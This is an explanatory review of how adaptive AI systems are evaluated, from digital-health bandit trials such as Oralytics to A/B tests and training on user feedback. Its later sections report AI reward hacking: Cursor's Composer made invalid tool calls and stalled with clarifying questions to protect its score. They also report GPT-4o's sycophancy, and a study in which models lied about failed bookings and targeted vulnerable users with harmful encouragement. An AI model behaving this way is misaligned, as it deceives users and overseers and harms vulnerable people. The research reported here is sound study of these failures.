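The simple averages are 78 seconds with a prompt and 92 without, so prompts seem to shorten brushing. This is because the algorithm sent most of them in the morning, when people brush for less time anyway. Researchers correct for this by weighting each result by 1 divided by the probability of the action that the algorithm took. Each evening result with a prompt then counts five times and each morning one 1.25 times, so mornings and evenings contribute equally. The weighted averages are 90 seconds with a prompt and 80 without, which gives the true effect of 10 seconds.

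The correction needs an exact record of the probabilities, and it works badly if any of them is close to 0% or 100%. Oralytics kept the chance of a prompt within a range set in advance, as Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*.

The result is the short-term effect of one prompt, given the other prompts the algorithm was sending at the time. It can't show whether weeks of prompts lead to healthier teeth.

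### The Oralytics trial

The main micro-randomised trial of Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, report that the trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. The team had designed the algorithm using an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. They had also run a pilot with ten people.

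Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. An hour before the person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. Some prompts offered a gift for the participant or for a favourite charity, and others contained feedback or a question.

The main outcome was the number of seconds someone brushed, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a limit of 180. The algorithm's reward was this number minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. The penalty applied when someone had recently received many prompts, especially if they were already brushing well. It let the bandit roughly account for later effects, although the designers had to choose its size.

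#### One policy for everyone

Every Sunday, the algorithm updated a single policy with the data from all participants so far. Someone who joined in the spring therefore benefited from what the algorithm had learned in the autumn. A separate policy for each person could have suited that person better, but it would have had only 140 noisy results to learn from.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation based on the participants' data. Simulated participants brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds under the shared policy and 69.4 under separate policies. Over 500 repetitions, this difference was too large to be due to chance, but a third of a second matters little in practice. For the quarter of people who brushed least, the simulation found no clear difference. Sharing a policy was a reasonable choice for this trial, but the comparison is weak evidence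 that the choice matters much.

#### Faults and fallback rules

An engineering fault caused the data of seven participants (about 9%) to be saved incorrectly, so the analysis of the algorithm covers the other 72. Excluding the seven would bias the results only if they differed from the rest.

The team had expected other faults and fixed three rules for them before the trial. If researchers improvise changes during a trial, nobody can later tell exactly which treatment they tested. The rules were:

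1. If a phone could not get new instructions, it used the last schedule it had downloaded. Each morning, the software prepared a schedule for the next 70 days in case this happened.
2. If the software could not build a schedule, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
3. If new data were missing or damaged, the algorithm stored what it had received but did not learn from it.

The trial needed all three:

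| Fault | Days affected | People affected at a time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down | 4 | 23 or 24 | 1 |
| The software could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Data on app use were missing | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The rules didn't cover everything. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another part of the system had not waited long enough for the algorithm's output and had sent some phones blank schedules (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*). Engineers fixed the fault the next business day and recorded which decisions it had affected. Without that record, an analyst could have mistaken the blank schedules for decisions by the algorithm not to send prompts.

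#### The missing main result

The trial's main question was how much a prompt changes the brushing that follows it. Trella and colleagues report what the algorithm learned but leave this analysis to a later paper, and no answer seems to have been published yet. The trial also had no group without the app, so it can't show whether people brushed better than they would have with ordinary dental advice.

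### Testing whether the learning was real

A learning algorithm can appear to have discovered something when its results are due to chance. Suppose the first few prompts on weekday mornings happen to precede good brushing. The algorithm then predicts a larger advantage for morning prompts and sends more of them, and a chart of its predictions looks like steady learning.

To check for this, researchers can rerun the trial in a simulated world where the prompt has no effect. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced this resampling test in *Did we personalize?* The Oralytics team applied it in four steps:

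1. They fitted a model to each of the 72 participants, which predicted how long the person would brush with and without a prompt.
2. They chose one situation and changed the models so that a prompt had no effect in it. They kept the effects in other situations as close to the originals as possible.
3. They reran the whole trial 500 times, with the same starting dates and weekly updates. The algorithm made new random choices each time.
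4. They compared the algorithm's predictions in the real trial with its predictions in the 500 simulated ones.

If the simulated trials often produce the same pattern, chance can explain the apparent learning. The comparison divides the predicted advantage by its standard deviation, so an advantage of 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 3 seconds counts as 2.

#### Real and apparent learning in Oralytics

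Trella and colleagues tested 16 situations. In one, it was evening, and the person had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing over the past week, had received prompts 20% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm learned that a prompt helped there. Its predictions moved well away from those in the simulated trials, so this learning was probably real.

The result was different in a similar situation, where it was morning, the person had received prompts 45% of the time, and the other details were the same. The predicted advantage rose during the trial, which again looked like learning, but simulated trials in which prompts had no effect produced very similar predictions. Chance is therefore enough to explain the rise, although prompts may still have had some effect in that situation.

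The algorithm also learned that morning prompts did not help if the person had received prompts 45% of the time, had brushed for about 100 seconds on average and had opened the app the day before. The test supported this finding too.

All the predictions come from the same five β values, so the 16 tests are not 16 separate discoveries. The results also depend on the simulated people, who matched the real ones closely on average. For example, the sensors recorded no brushing at 47.7% of decision times in the trial, compared with 47.3% in the simulation. But the researchers had fitted the models to these same data, so the match doesn't show how well the models would predict people's reactions to a different series of prompts.

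#### HeartSteps

Ghosh and colleagues developed the test for HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with mildly high blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, it decided whether to send an activity suggestion suited to the person's surroundings. The reward was based on the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. Unlike Oralytics, HeartSteps learned a separate policy for each of the 91 users. For the first week, it sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25%. After that, it used a form of Thompson sampling that kept the probability between 20% and 80%.

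The researchers first looked for users whose predicted advantage was almost always positive or almost always negative, which would suggest that the algorithm had learned whether suggestions helped them. They checked the prediction on each day of a 90-day period and set the cutoffs at 90% and 10% of days with a positive value. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this standard, and 17 of those had predictions that were almost always positive.

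In about 20% of the simulated trials without any effect, at least 18 users also met the criterion, so the total alone is not evidence of learning. But in those trials the extreme users were more often on the negative side, probably because the algorithm subtracted a penalty for the effect of each suggestion on later ones. None of the 500 simulated trials had 17 or more users on the positive side. This finding is promising, but it did not come from a planned test, because the researchers separated the two sides in a follow-up analysis.

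The researchers also compared each of the 18 users with simulated versions of the same person. For 13 users, simulations with no real effect rarely or never produced a pattern as extreme as the one observed. For the other five, the pattern could easily have been due to chance.

The test can also show which information is worth collecting. The HeartSteps team had expected three features to affect how well suggestions worked:

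| Feature | Users who seemed to respond differently | Could chance explain the number? |
|---|---|---|
| How much the person's steps at that time of day had varied over the past week | 39 of 60 | No |
| Whether the person was at home or work, or somewhere else | 7 of 12 | No |
| How much the person had used the app | 4 of 43 | Yes |

For most of the 39 users, the algorithm predicted a larger benefit when their steps had varied less. The result for location is based on only 12 people. For app use, the simulated trials without an effect produced more apparent responders than the real trial, so the team had a reason to redefine or drop that feature.

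### When repeated trials disagree

The resampling test checks whether an algorithm's apparent learning in one trial was luck. A separate question is whether a second trial of the same algorithm with new people would lead to the same conclusion. In an ordinary trial, adding participants makes this more likely, but Zhang and colleagues proved that with common bandit algorithms it may not help, however many people take part.

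#### An example with two decisions

The simplest example has only two decisions per person. A prompt has no effect at the first decision. By the second, people have grown tired of prompts, and sending one lowers the reward by 0.25. Without a prompt, the average reward is 0 at both decisions.

For the first decision, the algorithm gives each person a 50% chance of a prompt. It then compares the average rewards of the people who got one and the people who did not. The true difference is zero, but the measured difference will be slightly above or slightly below zero by luck. For the second decision, an algorithm called *epsilon-greedy* gives everyone a high probability of whichever action looks better. If that probability is 90%, the trial can go in two directions:

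| Measured difference at the first decision | Chance of a prompt at the second | Average reward over both decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly above zero | 90% | −0.1125 |
| Slightly below zero | 10% | −0.0125 |

As the number of people grows, the measured difference gets closer to zero. But it is still equally likely to be positive or negative, and the algorithm reacts to a tiny difference as strongly as to a large one. Even in simulated trials with 100,000 people each, the results fell into two separate groups. The average reward over many repetitions is −0.0625, but a research team runs only one trial and would report a figure close to one of the two extremes.

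Thompson sampling has the same problem in a less obvious form. As the number of people grows, the measured difference and the algorithm's uncertainty about it shrink at the same rate, so their ratio never settles on one value. In a very large trial of this kind, the chance of a prompt at the second decision is about equally likely to be any value between 0% and 100%.

#### Effects with opposite signs

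In a second example, the estimated effect of a treatment can even change sign. Each person has a score *x* between 0 and 1, and the true effect of the treatment is 1/3 − 2*x* + 2*x*². The treatment helps people with low or high scores and harms those in the middle. Both the algorithm and the researchers analysing the trial wrongly model the effect as a straight line.

With a 50% chance of treatment, the best-fitting straight line is flat at zero, so small random differences at the first decision determine which people the algorithm prefers to treat at the second. This affects the estimated treatment effect because a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the data lie. For people with a score of 0, the estimated effect was clearly positive in some trials and clearly negative in others. Increasing the trial size from 100,000 to 1,000,000 people hardly reduced this variation.

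These examples arise only when the algorithm estimates that the actions are about equally good and when its assumptions, or those of the later analysis, are wrong. If one action is clearly better, the algorithm will settle on it across large trials. Both conditions seem plausible in digital health, where the effects of messages are small and people's responses change over time.

#### A condition that prevents the problem

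Zhang and colleagues call a bandit *replicable* if two independent trials lead to nearly the same policy when both are large. Let π and π′ be the policies from the two trials. For any tolerance δ above zero, the probability that

the largest difference between π and π′ in any situation > δ

must approach zero as the number of people grows. This has to hold for every decision time and every population under consideration. If the algorithm also keeps trying all its actions often enough, and some technical assumptions hold, many standard estimates then approach the correct value as trials get larger.

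Epsilon-greedy fails because its probabilities jump when the estimated advantage crosses zero. A smooth curve avoids the jump. One option, called Boltzmann sampling, uses

chance of a prompt = p + (1 − 2p) / (1 + exp(−s × estimated advantage)),

where *p* is the lowest probability allowed and *s* sets how steep the curve is. With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 5, an estimated advantage of +0.01 gives a 51% chance and −0.01 gives 49%. Epsilon-greedy would give 90% and 10%. As the estimate approaches zero in large trials, the chance of a prompt approaches 50% in all of them.

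Oralytics used the same idea within Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling takes the distribution of the estimated advantage of sending a prompt, counts each positive value as 1 and every other value as 0, and uses the average as the probability of sending one. Oralytics replaced this jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve between its lowest and highest allowed probabilities, so a very small advantage leads to a moderate probability even after the algorithm has become certain about it.

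#### What replicability costs

A smoother algorithm chooses the worse option more often. In a simulated environment with 1,000 people and 50 decisions per person, Boltzmann sampling, the smoother of the two algorithms tested, earned an average reward of 0.21, while epsilon-greedy earned 0.46. Choosing at random would have earned about 0.05. But standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in only 23% of the epsilon-greedy trials, down from 61% with 100 people. With Boltzmann sampling, intervals from a method that accounts for the shared learning contained it in about 95% of trials.

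The problem did not appear in a simulation based on the Oralytics pilot. Both algorithms led to about 94 seconds of brushing, and the standard intervals worked for both. The danger therefore depends on the population, which researchers don't know before the trial. A smooth algorithm was a sensible precaution in this simulation because it barely affected brushing time, but the artificial example shows that it can make outcomes much worse elsewhere.

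### Records that allow others to check a trial

Even a replicable algorithm is hard to study if nobody can reconstruct what it did. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), researchers who worked on Oralytics and HeartSteps divide a project into three phases:

1. **Design.** The team tests possible algorithms on simulated users based on earlier data. It varies the size of the effects, the differences between people and the amount of missing data. Anyone who reruns a simulation with the same data, code and random seeds should get identical results.
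2. **Deployment.** The team connects the algorithm to the sensors, app and database, then tests the whole system, often with a small pilot. During the trial, the software records every input, decision, probability, update and random seed, along with the version of the code.
3. **Analysis.** The team estimates the effects and uses the results to design the next version.

The recommendations come from failures in the researchers' own trials. When recent step counts arrived late, HeartSteps used estimates instead. It did not save the estimates, and the real counts later filled the gaps. The final data set recorded people's steps more accurately, but researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. The system should have stored both the estimates and the real counts.

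In the pilot of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults reduce their cannabis use, the algorithm and the rest of the software shared one computer, and both crashed when it ran out of memory. On the first day of the trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the software didn't pass this information to the algorithm. The software's list of participants no longer matched the algorithm's, so one person received the decision meant for another. Engineers fixed this within a day.

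During the pilot, the team also had to fix a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. The fix conflicted with the principle of leaving the algorithm alone during a trial, but keeping a known error would have been worse. The engineers gave the corrected program a new version number, so analysts can tell which version made each decision.

For both Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers later recalculated every update from the stored data and got the same values the live system had used. The match is strong evidence that the records were complete, but it doesn't show that a new trial would find the same effects. Nobody has compared projects that follow the workflow with projects that don't.

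### Comparisons with ordinary care

Researchers can test whether a learning system helps patients by assigning some people to the system and others to ordinary care. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this kind with 278 people who had chronic back pain. One group was offered ten weekly 45-minute telephone therapy sessions. For the other group, an algorithm used patients' daily reports to decide each week whether to recommend a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

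After three months, the learning group scored 0.72 points better than the other group on a 24-point disability scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse. This met the standard set in advance for concluding that the new treatment was not meaningfully worse. After six months, 37% of the learning group and 19% of the other group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability. The learning group also needed less than half as much therapist time.

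These are impressive results for the treatment as a whole. They don't show how much the learning contributed, because a fixed mixture of long calls, short calls and messages might have worked just as well.

The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either text messages chosen by reinforcement learning or no messages. Adherence, measured by electronic pill bottles, was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is good evidence that the messages helped, although the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But because the control group received no messages, the trial can't rule out that ordinary reminders would have worked as well.

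A trial can separate these explanations by giving another group the same messages without the learning. In the PEARL trial, reinforcement learning chose the messages for one group of Fitbit users. After a month, this group walked about 300 more steps a day than users who got no messages, about 220 more than users who got random messages and about 240 more than users whose messages were chosen by fixed rules. Learning therefore seems to have added something, but the gain over the other messages was small, and the main analysis included fewer than 60% of the people enrolled.

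The next Oralytics trial will compare the app with ordinary care. Its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, describes 230 adults from community dental clinics in California. All of them get an electric toothbrush and standard instructions, and half also get the app for 19 weeks. The main outcome is how closely they follow the recommended brushing routine. Trella and colleagues had expected this phase to begin in spring 2025, but Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027.

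The trial should show whether the whole app improves brushing. No group will receive the same prompts at random or on a fixed schedule, so the trial won't show whether the app needs to learn.

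## What can logged data and live product experiments show?

A team that already has users can evaluate a new policy in two ways. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under an old policy to estimate how the new one would perform, without giving it to users. It works well for single decisions but quickly loses precision over a series of them. An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old version. It can detect small effects on real users, but a system can also score better in the test by earning higher ratings without serving people better.

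### Reweighting old records

Suppose a tutoring app shows each student either a worked example or a practice problem, then gives a quiz. The old policy shows the example 80% of the time, and the team wants to know what would happen at 50%. Importance weighting multiplies each student's score by

weight = π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where μ(a | s) is the probability that the old policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and π(a | s) is the same probability for the new policy. Scores after an example get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and scores after a problem get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. In an invented log, 800 students saw the example and averaged 60 points, while 200 got the problem and averaged 70. The estimate for the new policy is

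(800 × 0.625 × 60 + 200 × 2.5 × 70) / 1,000 = 65 points.

If a policy makes *T* decisions for each user, that user's weight W is the product of the weights for the separate decisions:

W = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)].

The estimated return of the new policy is then

(W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + W_nG_n) / n,

where G₁ to G_n are the returns of the *n* logged users.

Like the correction in micro-randomised trials, this estimate requires an exact record of the probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take. If a teacher overrides the app without recording it, the logged probabilities will be wrong. The estimate also assumes that future users resemble past ones.

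### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose the old policy picks between two actions at random, and the new policy always picks the same action in a given situation. Each logged decision has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the new policy. After ten decisions, about 1 user in 1,024 has a log that matches it throughout. That user gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the return is 1 if a student passes the final test and 0 otherwise, and half the students would pass under the new policy. A log of 10,000 students contains about ten who match, and the estimated pass rate has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. Trying the new policy on five students would be about as informative. With 1,000 logged students, there is a 38% chance that nobody matches, in which case the estimate is zero however good the policy is.

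Language models are an even harder case because each token of an answer is a separate decision. If a new model gives every token in a 100-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000.

### Getting more out of the log

A simple improvement is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. In the example, this gives the pass rate among the ten or so matching students, with a standard error of about 16 points. This introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

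An action can't affect a reward that came before it, so per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the weights of the decisions up to that point. The estimate then uses half the users for the reward after the first decision and an eighth of them for the reward after the third. This needs no assumptions beyond those of ordinary importance weighting, but it doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, as with a final test.

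A researcher can use every user's logged data to fit a model that predicts how people respond to each action, then simulate the new policy in that model. The estimate is usually much less noisy, but it assumes that the model is accurate in the situations the new policy will create, including those that are rare in the log.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. For a single decision, each person contributes

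predicted result under the new policy + weight × (actual result − predicted result for the action taken).

Suppose the old app chose between a practice problem and an example with equal probability, and the new one always gives a problem. A model predicts an average score of 60 after a problem, but the true average is 70. A student who got a problem and scored 70 has a weight of 2 and contributes 60 + 2 × (70 − 60), or 80. A student who saw an example has a weight of zero and contributes the predicted 60. With equal numbers of each, the average is 70, so the weights have corrected the model's error.

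With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the logged probabilities are right. It is also less noisy when the model is good, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extended the method to policies that make a series of decisions. In their experiments, its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. But ten decisions can still produce weights of 1,024, so the method needs a good model when the series is long.

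### Policies that choose lessons

Researchers have tested these ideas on students for a long time. Richard Smallwood tried out a policy for a teaching machine in a 1962 dissertation, before reinforcement learning existed as a field. In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed 41 controlled studies of policies that used data to decide what a student should do next:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
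| A learned policy beat every baseline | 21 |
| It helped only lower-performing students | 4 |
| It beat some baselines but not others | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| A baseline won | 1 |

(The categories add up to 40, so the review seems to have left one study out of its count.)

The successes were mostly in simple tasks. Learned policies beat the baselines in 11 of 14 studies of vocabulary and similar material, where each item is separate and psychologists have good models of forgetting. None clearly succeeded at ordering topics that build on each other, such as the parts of a mathematics course. Only three of 15 classroom studies found that a learned policy beat the baselines. The baselines were also often weak. Of the 24 studies that the review counts as finding a benefit, 17 compared the policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had no record of success.

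Several of the studies that found no benefit had first tested their policies in a single fitted model, which predicted better results than students later achieved. As with training on simulated users, searching for the highest-scoring policy tends to select policies whose results the model overestimates.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill had this problem in their work on software that teaches fractions. After one experiment found no benefit, they tested the next policy on several models fitted to data from over 1,300 students. The policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped skills that a student had probably mastered. The models predicted an improvement of 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test, and most predicted at least one point. In the next experiment, with 220 fourth and fifth graders, students with the new policy averaged 7.97 points and those with the old one averaged 8.12.

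The models took the time for each problem from the old records, in which students had usually reached the "quick" problems after a lot of practice. When the new policy put these problems first, students needed much longer for them. All the models assumed the recorded times would still apply, so their agreement couldn't reveal the mistake. The new students also differed from those in the old records.

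Importance weighting worked better in Mandel, Liu and colleagues, *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*. The researchers used it to choose policies for an educational game, then tested the best ones on 2,000 students. The learned policy significantly beat both a random order and one designed by experts, raising the reward by 32%. But the reward depended on how many levels students completed, so the result doesn't show that students learned more.

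### How an A/B test works

An A/B test needs no model of the user and no logged probabilities. The software assigns users at random to the old or the new version, and both groups use the product at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects them equally. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

p_B − p_A ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B],

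where p_A and p_B are the rates in the two groups, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe in unusual detail a test of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

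| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate (95% confidence interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Detecting a 10% increase in a rate of 1 in 1,000, with 80% power, takes about 1.6 million prompts per version, so a million prompts is a small sample for such a rare event. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat each prompt as independent even though the test assigned whole users. If each user sent ten prompts, and the outcomes for one user had a correlation of 0.05, the standard errors would be 20% larger. The 9.7% increase would then no longer be statistically significant, but the 28% increase clearly would be.

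The version with the highest weight on hearts had the larger increase, but it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues write that they raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

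The same project offers some support for testing with a learned model first. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate of hearts on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. A version trained to raise the predicted rate can score well by exploiting the model's errors.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

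Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, which can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on live use. Software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. Cursor updates the model using these rewards, runs automatic tests to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

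Jackson and colleagues argue for training on real use because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. With fast updates, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained, which avoids most of the difficulty of using old records.

They report three changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
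| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the post gives no sample sizes, starting rates or confidence intervals. It also doesn't state whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had kept 80% of edits before and the change is relative, the new rate would be about 81.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 7,300 independent edits per version, which is probably a small number for a product with this much use. The changes are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but readers can't check this without the missing figures.

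Kept edits are a better sign of usefulness than hearts, because a programmer has a reason to remove bad code. But they can still mislead, because users typically react within an hour, while a bug may take weeks to appear. By then the company may have deployed many newer versions of the system.

#### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's Composer model sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. At first, the training system threw away examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

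The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits that the model made, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. A single conversation could look reasonable, because good assistants also ask when a request is unclear. The company noticed the fault because the share of replies with edits was falling sharply, and it changed the reward.

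Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulator, since real users want their work done and will object. This is plausible for broken code, which a programmer is likely to notice, but less convincing when users like the result or can't see what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

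OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The company trusted the users' response and began the release on 24 April, finishing the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

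OpenAI published two explanations for the sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, which is more specific, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the role of the ratings remains uncertain.

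The A/B test may have measured users' reactions correctly, but it was a mistake to treat those reactions as a sufficient test of whether the model was good for people. Measuring for longer would not necessarily have helped. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day, so a measure of daily use would also have favoured it.

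OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before a release.
- Some new versions will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first change matters most, because it allows a tester's judgment to overrule a favourable average. It made these commitments within days of the withdrawal, and the two accounts contain no evidence of how well they worked.

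### Raising the score by influencing the user

A system that learns from user ratings can get better ratings by doing a better job, but also by changing what the user believes or hiding a failure. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first controlled demonstrations of these last two behaviors in language models. The researchers took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

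In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage it because some users approved of replies that did so.

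#### When only a few users are vulnerable

The researchers then made 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An A/B test could easily miss a change that affects only a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose training raises approval from 20% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and leaves it unchanged among the rest. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement. General safety tests may also miss the change. After training with a user population that was 2% vulnerable, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

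Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, this filtering replaced lies about the booking with subtler attempts to discourage the trip, such as raising doubts about the weather.

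The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. That finding makes it less likely that the effect occurs only with simulated users.

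#### How much flattery comes from ratings?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that disagrees 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer has a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the simplest theory, the best policy multiplies the original odds of agreeing by

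exp(reward advantage / penalty strength).

If the original model agrees half the time, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 raises this to 88%, and a strength of 0.05 raises it to 98%. Raters who are almost indifferent can therefore produce an assistant that nearly always agrees.

Real preference data are less uniform than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that, on average, people somewhat preferred more validating answers. But ties were common, and the preference varied in size between collections and was often largest where agreeing was the right thing to do.

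Much of the flattery may also come from earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each training stage for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and being too supportive when giving advice. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

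One of the largest increases in agreement with users came after preference training. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after learning from examples, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The final increase is hard to explain by human ratings alone.

These findings don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. The open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from their users' ongoing reactions. Even if an assistant learns most of its flattery from examples, adding a new reward for pleasing users may still make it noticeably more flattering.

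### Who can run these tests, and who can check them

Researchers can run live experiments on their own apps, as Mandel and colleagues did with a game. For a widely used assistant, only the company can assign users to different versions, and it decides what to publish. Meta's researchers gave enough figures for readers to recalculate the confidence intervals, but removed the numbers from the chart comparing predicted and actual rates of heart reactions. OpenAI's accounts contain no figures from A/B tests.

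Public benchmarks only partly fill the gap. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that scores on public coding tests often reflect real usefulness only loosely. The company relies on CursorBench, a private collection of tasks from its own engineers' work. The correct solution to a typical CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. The requests are also shorter and vaguer, as real ones tend to be. These differences probably make CursorBench a better test of daily programming, but outsiders can't run it, and Cursor's engineers may not work like its customers.

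Outsiders can prompt a released model and measure how often it flatters people, which works for faults that appear with almost everyone. Williams and colleagues argue that detecting behaviour aimed at a small group requires prompts like those used in training, which normally only the developer has. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training because the developers of the three models they studied had published the intermediate versions and most of the data. OpenAI has published neither for the GPT-4o update.

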